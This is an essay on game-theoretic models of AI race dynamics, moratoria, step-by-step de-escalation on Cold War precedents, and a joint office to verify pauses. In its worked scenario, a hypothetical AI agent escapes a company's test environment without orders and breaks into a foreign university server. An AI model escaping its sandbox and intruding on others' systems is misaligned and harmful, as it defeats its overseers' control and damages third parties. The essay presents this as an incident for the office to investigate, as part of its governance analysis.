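With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers as before, pacing is worth 0.40. Secret acceleration is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once, 0.38 if the lag is 0.25, and 0.40 if the lag is 0.61. With any longer lag, secret acceleration is worth more than pacing, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium. When the hazard is lower, the rival must detect cheating sooner for pacing to remain an equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.6, just inside the middle region, the longest lag that allows this is 0.09.

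If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing remains an equilibrium however long the lag. But with a lag, mutual racing is always a possible equilibrium outcome too. If two firms are level and one slows down, the other sets the frontier, so the first gives up profit without escaping the danger. So when development is hidden, even a very high risk does not guarantee restraint, and a focal point could matter above the middle region as well as inside it.

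Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest an outside evaluator who works inside the company, such as METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Such an evaluator shortens the lag but does not by itself give a rival enough time to catch up. Their assumption that undeployed models pose no risk simplifies the mathematics but is doubtful for AI, because a loss of control could begin inside a laboratory.

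### A moratorium between two states

Roussel and colleagues model states directly, in a game that the two play only once. Whether they race or pause, one of them eventually wins, and the payoffs depend on four quantities:

- **The capability gap.** The larger the leader's advantage, the more likely it is to win if both states make the same choice.
- **The winner's advantage, W.** A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
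- **The cost of losing control, K** (C in the paper). It falls on both states and can be much larger than 1, the value of a safe win.
- **Technological uncertainty, σ.** The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chances.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a winner that paused has none. They take this figure from surveys of AI researchers. In the largest of these, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent put the likelihood of a disaster on this scale at 10 per cent or more.

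Suppose two states are equally capable, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, but 15 per cent of its victories end in catastrophe. Its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15K), which falls below 0.5 once K exceeds about 1.6. Above that value, a state prefers to pause if it expects its rival to do the same.

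Pausing while the rival races is much less attractive, because the state's chance of winning drops to about 18 per cent and the rival may still cause a catastrophe that harms both. A state would pause against a racing rival only if K exceeded about 8.9. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria when K is between 1.6 and 8.9.

The general formulas use *q*, the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice, s = 0.85 for the chance that a racer's victory is safe, and B = (1 − s)/σ for the boost that racing gives. A state prefers to pause

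- against a rival that pauses, if K ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1
- against a rival that races, if K ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Both thresholds fall when winning matters less or technological uncertainty is greater. They also rise with *q*, so they are higher for the laggard, whose rival is more likely to win. Working out the formulas for three cases, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, shows the effect of a gap.

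| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both outcomes are equilibria | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | K below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | K below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | K below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call these four outcomes Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. The range in which the outcome depends on expectations is wide when the states are level, shrinks as the gap between them grows, and disappears once the leader is far enough ahead. In the last row, the laggard would not pause in response to a public finding that the leader will, because it would see the finding only as confirmation that it has an opening.

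In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can safely wait while its rival catches up because only the frontier creates danger. In the moratorium model, by contrast, a laggard that races may overtake a cautious leader and lose control of what it builds. Which model fits AI better depends partly on whether the laggard is repeating steps the leader has already made safe or cutting corners to pass it.

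The moratorium model also understates what both sides give up by pausing, because it assumes that one of them still wins the prize afterward, without any risk. A real moratorium might last for decades, or end with a technology that is only somewhat safer. Either would make pausing less attractive than the thresholds imply. Even so, two very different models show that mutual restraint can be an equilibrium without enormous risk or perfect trust. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a game about AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

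Roussel and colleagues also argue that states now expect more harm from losing control than they used to, so a moratorium may be closer to their self-interest than critics think. They point to open letters by researchers, to polls, and to the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. This evidence shows that concern has spread. But the polls are mostly of Americans, signing a declaration requires little of a government, and none of the evidence measures how the leaders of the United States or China would weigh a catastrophe against winning.

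### How people play an AI race

In both models, competitors calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a similar situation. The experimenters recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. They paired the participants and told each one to act for a company in a technological race.

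In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward by one step and an unsafe choice moved it forward by 1.5 steps. A player who chose unsafe against a safe rival earned 2.4 points in that round, and the rival earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round.

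The arithmetic is simplest if each player must choose safe or unsafe play for the whole game. If both play safe, each gets 59 points, and a player who switches to unsafe play expects 121.6 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the maximum risk. If both play unsafe, each expects 68 × (1 − *p*), and a player who switches to safe play gets 5.4. Mutual safety is therefore an equilibrium if *p* is at least about 0.515, and mutual unsafe play is one if *p* is at most about 0.921. Between these values both are equilibria, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

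The treatments with 60 and 90 per cent risk both lie in this range, but choosing safe requires much more trust in the rival at 60 per cent. At that risk, a player should choose safe only if the rival is more than about 68 per cent likely to do so. At 90 per cent risk, a 3 per cent likelihood is enough, so one would expect players to be much more cautious.

| Maximum risk | Players | Share of unsafe choices from the second round on |
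|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Players were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, although the experimenters had predicted before collecting the data that they would be. The experimenters had also predicted that people with a greater taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would play differently, but they found no sign of this. The difference between the 10 per cent treatment and the others is modest, and it is hard to interpret because the experimenters added that treatment later, with a different mix of nationalities.

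The rival's previous move was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. The experimenters looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, and it was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis they had planned. But the pattern fits a long record of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which many people copy the other player's last move.

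The effect in the paper's title has weaker support. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often in some analyses, but the result depended on which other variables the experimenters included. In the most favourable analysis, the *p*-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Once players can react to each other, the range between 0.515 and 0.921 no longer holds. The experimenters also considered two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Always choosing safe is then not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can choose unsafe once, choose safe from then on, and win by half a step at almost no risk. At 90 per cent risk, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other. A player who copies an unsafe rival stays half a step behind and so never faces the setback, which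 only a winner can suffer.

The main reason for caution in applying the experiment to AI is that falling behind protected players from the danger, whereas a state that loses control of a superintelligent system would also harm its rivals. The players also could not communicate, and they had no agreement to keep or institution to consult. The experiment therefore shows how a race might look without a shared institution, but not what one would add.

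### What happens when people play governments

Role-playing games include some of what experiments leave out. In the tabletop exercise *Intelligence Rising*, two teams usually play states and two play technology companies. Each team has its own goals, invests in AI research and takes other actions, some of them secret, and a facilitator decides the outcomes. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024 in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*.

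Teams found cooperation difficult and usually achieved it only when a government took charge of its companies by nationalising them or partnering with them. States often opened negotiations near the end of the game, when the most advanced AI was close, and under that pressure they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides. When they did draft a hurried agreement, one side often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military force. Deception was common throughout. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance capabilities until safety research is complete, then continues in secret.

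In the facilitators' judgement, the best outcomes came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and then agreeing on a treaty with strict verification. They also came to see a guarantee that each state would keep its autonomy and form of government as critical. Such a guarantee would make coming second less harmful, as a smaller winner's advantage does in the moratorium model. Even when states kept to an agreement, a dice roll still decided whether the AI was safe.

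The four standard teams do not include an international body. The facilitators tried adding other teams in early, less structured versions of the game, but those with neither advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it had few possible actions and rarely changed the result. This is mildly discouraging for a shared body that can offer only its findings. But the facilitators score hard power, soft power, cyber power and money, which leaves no obvious way to represent influence that works through what others expect. We can also learn little from these trials about a third competitor with its own frontier AI.

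It is doubtful how much of this applies to real governments. The facilitators designed the game, judged the players' actions and interpreted the results. They relied partly on memory, with written records of only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge most of these problems. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and the five conference games took place at meetings of the Effective Altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Some findings also follow from the rules. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that governments in the game are often too slow.

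Another problem is that a student who plays a president for an afternoon has no voters, generals or party to answer to. Replacing people with software distorts the game in a different way. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), about an Arctic defence wargame in which AI modelled the adversary, warns that simulated states can behave too rationally, without reflecting the psychology of leaders or the politics of their regimes.

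Games are still useful for finding ways an agreement can fail. If teams of well-informed people who want to avoid catastrophe repeatedly leave negotiations until it is too late, real governments could do the same. But we can't use the share of games that ended badly to forecast how often this would happen.

### When states disagree about the risk

The models share the assumption that both sides know how dangerous the race is, and this may matter more than any of their numbers. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs to future work, though they expect such differences to affect whether a moratorium is rational. Governments have no agreed estimate of the danger. In the survey behind the 15 per cent estimate, roughly half or more of the researchers put the likelihood of disaster below 10 per cent, so a government can find experts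 to support almost any view of the risk.

Suppose one government thinks the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.3. With the numbers used earlier, the first believes it is in the middle region and would pace if its rival did. The second believes it is in the region where racing is the only equilibrium, and expects a payoff of 0.43 from mutual racing and 0.40 from mutual pacing. No assurance about the first government's intentions will change its mind. If the first government understands this, it will race too.

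States can end up in different regions even if they agree about the technology. A government facing an election soon may give little weight to risks that build up late in a race. Changes of president often disrupted American strategy in *Intelligence Rising*, and a real change of president could abruptly move a country from one region to another.

Better information could narrow the gap, but governments may not say what they believe. A privately alarmed government has a reason to appear relaxed, since a state that seems happy to race can ask for more in return for slowing down. A joint scientific assessment would be harder to use as a bargaining tactic than a government's own statements. But it would help only if it changed what the less worried government believes about the danger, and not only what it expects its rival to do.

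Mutual pacing can be an equilibrium even if the two governments disagree about the size of the hazard. If one puts it at 0.6 and the other at 2, both still prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. But the less worried government then determines how much secrecy the arrangement can survive. It would be tempted to cheat as soon as the detection lag exceeded 0.09, while the more worried government would keep to the agreement even if the lag were long.

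## How rivals de-escalate step by step

When two governments are already racing, one has to slow down first, and the other may not follow. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to start de-escalating without a treaty, called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT). One side takes a small peaceful step and invites the other to do the same. The steps get larger as long as both sides keep reciprocating.

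Osgood had the nuclear arms race in mind. An essay in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his rules, which amount to a procedure:

1. Announce the step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite a reply.
2. Carry it out, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
3. Keep taking steps of different kinds for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.
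4. Take bigger risks only as the rival responds.

The invitation leaves the rival free to choose its reply. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, explains that a tense rival would probably see any specific demand as asking too much. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports that Osgood described a good first step as "a template for equivalent activities on the other side". If the rival does something hostile, the initiator should respond firmly enough to avoid looking weak, but not so harshly that it ends the effort.

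### Copying a rival and persuading it

The best-known strategy for repeated games is tit-for-tat, which did very well in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. A player cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. If two states play this way with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (T = 3, C = 2, R = 0, S = −1), each gets 2 in every round.

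Tit-for-tat does not help two states that are already racing, because each will copy the other's racing indefinitely. It also copes badly with mistakes. If one state races once by accident, the two then take turns racing alone, and each gets an average payoff of 1 per round instead of 2. The state that made the mistake could end this by holding back for one round while its rival races, as a kind of apology. But *Don't Look Back in Anger* points out that the standard models assume both sides agree about who did what. If each side thinks the other started it, each waits for the other to apologize. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, similarly argues that reciprocity depends on being able to tell cooperation from defection.

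Under GRIT, one side starts de-escalation by accepting a loss. A state that restrains alone for one round gets −1 instead of the 0 it would get from mutual racing. If the rival then matches it and both keep to restraint, each gets 2 in every later round. If the state values each round at 0.9 times the one before, those later payoffs are worth 18 now, so the step is worth taking if the chance of a match is better than one in 18. At a weight of 0.5, they are worth only 2, and the chance must be better than one in two. Smaller steps reduce the loss. If a step a tenth as large brings a tenth of the loss, a state can take ten of them without a reply and lose roughly as much as it would in one full round of lone restraint.

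A small step may not persuade a rival. In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's account of reassurance, a state does not know whether its rival is trustworthy (prefers mutual restraint to racing alone) or exploitative (prefers racing alone). A risky step is better evidence of trustworthiness than a promise if a trustworthy state is more willing than an exploitative one to take the risk.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Beijing is trustworthy. It also thinks a trustworthy Beijing would be 80 per cent likely to take a certain step, and an exploitative one 20 per cent likely. If Beijing takes the step, Washington should raise its estimate to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73 per cent. In the assurance game with a threshold of one half, the new estimate is high enough to change Washington's choice. If both kinds of state were equally likely to take the step, the estimate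 would stay at 40 per cent.

The laboratory experiments in Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (2020) strongly supported the direction of the effects that Kydd's model predicts. Governments still have difficulty finding a step that gives up enough to be credible without being too dangerous to take. Osgood's steps give up little by design, so an exploitative state could take several of them and wait for a better moment to cheat. Bidgood's *Just GRIT and Bear It* mentions a similar objection by the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who kept its word over small matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation are greater. Osgood moved some way towards his critics, and by 1980 he had ten criteria instead of six, with much more emphasis on protecting the initiator from a rival that defects.

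### How much the future must matter

Once both states are holding back, each needs a reason not to race again, such as the threat of permanent racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The states place weight δ on the future.

A state that keeps to restraint gets C in every round. Its total payoff is C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A state that races gets T once and R in every later round, which adds up to T + δR/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

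C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ T − δ(T − R), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

The numerator is what a state gains by cheating for one round, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the punishment begins. With T = 3, C = 2 and R = 0, the threshold for two states is one third. A state with a weight of 0.9 gets 20 from restraint and 3 from cheating, so it holds back. With a weight of 0.2, it gets only 2.5 from restraint, so it cheats.

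The payoff S does not appear in this formula. It determines how much a state risks by going first, but not whether mutual restraint lasts once it exists.

Permanent punishment is a poor model of de-escalation, which states are supposed to resume after a lapse. Suppose instead that both states race for *k* rounds after a breach and then go back to restraint. The cheater still gains T − C at once, but now loses C − R for only *k* rounds. Restraint holds if

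T − C ≤ (C − R) × (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)

| Length of punishment | Lowest weight that sustains restraint | Cost to each state, at a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 2 rounds | 0.37 | 3.4 |
| 3 rounds | 0.34 | 4.9 |
| Permanent | 0.33 | 18 |

Two or three rounds of punishment deter almost as well as permanent racing and do far less harm, which matters a great deal if the alarm was false. But both states have to know when the punishment ends. If one goes back to restraint after two rounds and the other after three, the first will see the third round as a new breach.

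### Kennedy's initiative of 1963

The first large test of Osgood's idea came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. On 10 June 1963, Kennedy (1963) said in *American University Commencement* that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. The Soviet Union stopped jamming the American radio broadcasts that carried the speech and printed the full text in its main newspapers. Five days after the speech, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered factories to stop producing strategic bombers. By 20 June the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline for crises. In late July they finished negotiating a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they signed with Britain on 5 August.

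Over the next months, according to Bunn, both sides also cut their production of nuclear material for weapons, their military spending and the number of troops facing each other in Central Europe. The two governments consulted informally about each cut but did not negotiate the cuts in detail or verify them. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed the sequence in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He argued that the initiatives worked but the American government lost its nerve. By autumn it thought that public hopes in the West were getting out of hand, and an election year was approaching. West Germany objected more and more strongly. Time's *Cold War* had reported that its government feared the Moscow talks would raise East Germany's diplomatic status. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives, and Washington had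 to match them or spoil the new mood. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Bunn says that the sequence lasted longer than Etzioni thought, because Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson.

Kennedy was probably not following Osgood's plan. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bidgood finds Osgood's book listed in Kennedy's papers, but somebody sent it to the White House, so the listing is weak evidence that Kennedy used it. Kennedy's promise also depended on what others did, which makes it closer to tit-for-tat than to Osgood's rule of continuing regardless of the other side's response.

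A more serious criticism is that both sides may have wanted the treaty anyway. Goodby recounts that Washington had sought a test ban since 1958. According to the JFK Library, the same speech announced talks that Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had already agreed to hold. American University's *Norman Cousins JFK's Historic Peace Speech* describes how Cousins, a magazine editor, had met Khrushchev in April and told Kennedy of the Soviet leader's frustration. An article in The New York Review of Books argues that the demands on limited Soviet resources led Khrushchev to accept the ban. Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, doubted the psychology behind the whole approach because he thought the Cold War rested on national interests, not on misunderstandings that friendly gestures could clear up.

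Despite these criticisms, the case still fits a narrower claim, that a public step can help rivals act on an interest they already share. Both governments had reasons to want a treaty but had failed for five years to get one, and they finished one within seven weeks of the speech. The case is poor evidence that a public step can create a shared interest, and the fright over Cuba may explain much of their progress.

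In an earlier attempt, the nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 30 August 1961, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Kennedy explained the following year why he would not try another such moratorium. In a speech quoted in *The Outlook at Geneva*, he said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, or hold large laboratories on standby in case another country broke its word. A pause may therefore be harder to reverse than it looks on paper. His 1963 offer avoided much of this problem because it let both countries keep testing underground.

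### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The second case involved much larger steps. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from around the world, except for a small force in Europe, and destroy most of them. It would also remove such weapons from surface ships and take its strategic bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar Soviet measures on 5 October. Bush announced more cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin answered for Russia the next day. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction the country has made in so short a time.

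Susan Koch, who worked on arms control in Bush's National Security Council, recalls that a very small group prepared the plan in three weeks (quoted in Union of Concerned Scientists, *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*, 2016). Bush encouraged the Soviet Union to reciprocate, but most of the American measures did not depend on its doing so. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) adds that the process was also fast because a president can take steps like these without a vote in the legislature.

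The announcement surprised Moscow less than it surprised the public. Bush telephoned Gorbachev beforehand, according to History News Network's report on the declassified transcripts (2016). The National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) finds that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Kennedy's team had also consulted the Soviet government before his speech. In both cases, the state that moved first had good private grounds to expect a response.

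We should not expect two states racing to build frontier AI to de-escalate as quickly. The Soviet Union was falling apart in 1991, and many of the weapons had lost their purpose when the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance, dissolved that July. Those weapons had become a burden, so giving them up was much easier than giving up a possible lead in AI would be. The pledges were also politically rather than legally binding, and Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, describes them as non-verifiable.

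Two successes cannot show how often such steps work, especially since people remember them partly because they succeeded. Statistical studies might, but in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, Goldstein and Freeman (1991) found errors of specification and measurement in earlier studies of whether great powers reciprocate, and criticized most of them for neglecting China.

### A long future can delay agreement

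The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that valuing the future more can both help and hinder restraint. He divides cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over terms, then enforce them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The more states value the future, the easier an agreement is to enforce, which is the effect the threshold formula describes. But each state also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it cares more about the years it will live under them.

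In the choice between a freeze and a higher ceiling on AI development, each state gets a payoff of 4 per round under the limit it prefers, 3 under the other limit, and 1 if they fail to agree. A state that holds out for one round therefore loses 2 compared with accepting the other limit, but gains 1 in every later round if its rival then gives in. If the state values each round 0.9 times as much as the one before, holding out is worthwhile when the rival is more than 22 per cent likely to give in. At 0.99, a chance of just over 2 per cent is enough. Below two thirds, holding out is never worthwhile.

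Fearon finds that trade and arms control negotiations fit this pattern of damaging standoffs. His argument poses a problem for any plan to build a permanent institution, because an institution that makes states expect to deal with each other for decades also makes favourable initial terms more valuable.

GRIT partly avoids this difficulty because each side chooses its own steps and neither has to accept the other's terms. Expiry dates also help. If the limit in the example lapses after four rounds, whatever happens, a state with a weight of 0.9 should hold out only if its rival is more than 82 per cent likely to give in. The threat that sustains restraint can still work when terms expire, because it depends on the two states continuing to deal with each other, not on their keeping the same terms. But governments know that the first terms tend to become the starting point for the next, so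 they may hold out for better terms even in a short agreement.

### When there may be no next round

Threatening to race later does not deter a state that expects to win before the threat can be carried out. If a state could gain a decisive lead in AI through one burst of secret development, its rival might never get the chance to punish it.

The formula can include this danger. Let *d* be the chance that one round of racing alone produces a lead that nobody can undo, and suppose that the winner then gets T in every later round. Restraint now requires

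δ × (1 − d) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

With the usual numbers and a weight of 0.9, restraint holds as long as *d* is below about 63 per cent. If a decisive lead is worth 10 per round instead of 3, the limit falls to 19 per cent. Restraint therefore depends heavily on how valuable governments think such a lead would be. Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, which is a reason to put the value lower.

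In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed final round, both states race in that round because nothing follows it. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end does less harm. If a state with a weight of 0.9 thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of another round, its effective weight is 0.45, still above one third. A fixed final round does not cause this problem in an assurance game, where mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in a single round.

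The best reply to the objection is to keep each round short and each step small, so that a rival who cheats can gain little before the other side responds. Whether this works depends on how quickly rivals can detect a breakout and whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps.

Even then, a laggard may expect the balance of power to move against it. Fearon (1995) identified this kind of commitment problem as a cause of war. Two states may both prefer a bargain to fighting but be unable to promise credibly to keep it. Tingley adds that caring more about the future makes the problem worse, because a state that expects to be weak later has more to lose by waiting. If a laggard expects its rival to abandon restraint once it is strong enough, the laggard may choose to race while it still can.

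### What a first step in AI could look like

A small first step might be to pause one kind of training for a fixed period. A government could announce that, for 90 days from a stated date, no developer in its territory would train models to carry out cyberattacks. It would invite its rival to take a comparable step of its own choosing, and say that it would consider a longer or wider pause if the rival did so. After the 90 days, developers could resume this training without the government breaking its promise.

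Advance notice of large training runs would be a more modest step. Each government might tell the other 30 days before a developer began a run above a certain amount of computing power. Notice doesn't leave researchers idle, so it avoids the problem Kennedy had with his laboratories. The rival could also check the notices if it could observe the data centre. But notice doesn't slow development, and an exploitative state could report most runs and hide the most important one.

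There is already a modest precedent for going first. Bunn mentions that the Biden administration made political commitments on the military use of AI, including one that a human would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Xi later accepted the same principle in his 2024 understanding with Biden. This sequence resembles Osgood's procedure, but there is no public sign that either government gave up anything it had planned to do, so on Kydd's account neither should have found the other's commitment very reassuring.

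Bush commanded the weapons he withdrew, but companies own most frontier AI. To make a larger sacrifice, a president might have to begin with models that the government itself pays for, or persuade the leading developers to pause together. Osgood's advice to let the rival choose its reply can also make replies hard to compare. If Washington pauses one kind of training and Beijing responds by giving notice of its large training runs, the two governments may disagree about whether Beijing has matched the step, and so about whether the next one should be larger.

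## What a shared body does in each round

When two governments disagree about whether their steps match, a shared body could settle the question, ideally before either acts. It would also have work to do at several later points in the round.

### One round from start to finish

Suppose the United States and China adopt the 90-day pause on training models for cyberattacks and set up a small joint office to run it.

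The office first records a baseline of which developers were doing this kind of training, in which data centres and with how much computing power. Without a baseline, neither government can show that it has slowed down. Each government also has a reason to exaggerate its own baseline, because a high figure makes later activity look like a cut. Each therefore needs a chance to dispute the other's figures before the 90 days begin.

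The office then schedules a review for day 80, which leaves ten days to decide whether to extend the pause. It sets the date in advance so that no government has to ask for a review, since asking would look like an accusation.

During the pause, both governments send the office declarations at agreed intervals and report anything unusual as soon as they learn of it. On day 40, without orders from anyone, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escapes from an American company's test environment and breaks into a server at a Chinese university. The office has to establish whether this was an accident or a violation, then publish its finding to both governments at the same time and in the same words.

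The finding also has to set out what happens next. The company might have to stop its tests until it has fixed the fault. China might be free to suspend its own pause for two weeks, with both sides returning to full restraint on day 60. The return date matters most, because it keeps either side from mistaking the last part of the other's retaliation for a new breach.

### A judge with no police

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) presents an economic model of how an institution can keep people honest without the power to force them. The model is based on the merchants of medieval Europe, who met at fairs such as those of Champagne in France and then went home, beyond the reach of the fairs' local courts.

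Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each, a trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and two cheats earn nothing. No two traders ever meet twice, and none of them knows what a new partner did before. Nobody can punish a cheat under these conditions, so everybody cheats. The model then adds a judge, and each trade goes through six steps:

1. Before trading, each trader can pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
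2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim can complain at a cost of C, but only if he paid for the enquiry first.
4. The judge, who never makes a mistake, awards damages if the complaint is true.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge keeps a permanent record of any refusal.

A cheat pays because his future partners will ask about him, and nobody trades honestly with a person who has an unpaid judgment. If F is what the damages cost the cheat, and δ is the weight on the future, honest trade is an equilibrium when

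(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ F ≥ α − 1

and the victim receives at least the C that complaining costs. Damages must cancel the gain from cheating, but they must not exceed the value of staying in business.

In the paper's most demanding example, cheating pays 7, the enquiry costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, and a complaint costs 3. Transferring property destroys half its value, so damages that cost the cheat 6 give the victim 3, just enough to cover the complaint. The damages cancel the cheat's gain, but at a weight of 0.9, future trade is worth slightly more than 6 to him, so he pays them.

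Much of this carries over to states. They can gain from cheating in the short run, no police force enforces the verdict, and someone has to find it worthwhile to complain. The upper limit on damages applies too, since a state will leave if the terms for resuming restraint are a greater burden than the arrangement is worth. The rule about complaints is worth copying, because if only governments with up-to-date declarations could bring a complaint, each would have a selfish reason to keep its declarations current.

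Other assumptions in the model fit the AI race badly. Merchants needed the judge's records because they kept meeting strangers, whereas the United States and China face each other in every round. Milgrom and colleagues point out that institutions are often unnecessary when everyone knows what happened. Rival states mainly lack knowledge of what the other is doing now, and Milgrom and colleagues simply assume that the judge can find this out. A merchant could also refuse to deal with a cheat and find another partner, but the United States cannot replace China with another partner in pacing AI development. A boycott would have to come from other countries that consulted the record before doing business.

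The paper does relax its assumption that the judge is honest, and considers one who might threaten to invent an unpaid judgment unless an honest trader pays a bribe. If paying once would invite more demands and future trade is valuable enough, the trader does best to refuse, and the judge gains nothing from the threat. Milgrom and colleagues thought the hardest bribe to prevent would be one from a guilty trader who wants his record hidden. A body that depends on two powerful members for its budget would face a similar temptation.

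Historians also dispute the example. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. This doesn't affect the model's logic, but it removes the best-known evidence that such a system worked without force behind it.

### What a false alarm costs

Investigators make mistakes. If a false accusation ends cooperation for good, and the chance of one is 10 per cent in each round, cooperation lasts 10 rounds on average (1 divided by 0.1), or about two and a half years with 90-day rounds. If the chance is 2 per cent, cooperation lasts 50 rounds on average, or more than twelve years.

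A false alarm does less harm if the two states return to restraint afterwards. The table shows what the whole arrangement is worth to each state at the start, using the earlier payoffs of 2 for mutual restraint and 0 for mutual racing, with a weight of 0.9.

| Chance of a false alarm per round | If it leads to permanent racing | If it leads to two rounds of racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
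| 2% | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 17.1 |

With these numbers, ending the punishment on time is worth about as much as preventing four false alarms in five.

Short punishments, however, deter cheating only if detection is more likely. A state that cheats for one round gains 1. If being caught led to permanent racing, it would lose 18, so a one-in-18 chance of detection would be enough to deter it. If being caught led to only two rounds of racing, it would lose 3.4, so the chance of detection would have to be about 29 per cent. A body that demands stronger proof before accusing anyone will raise fewer false alarms but also miss more cheats, so there is a limit to how much proof it can demand.

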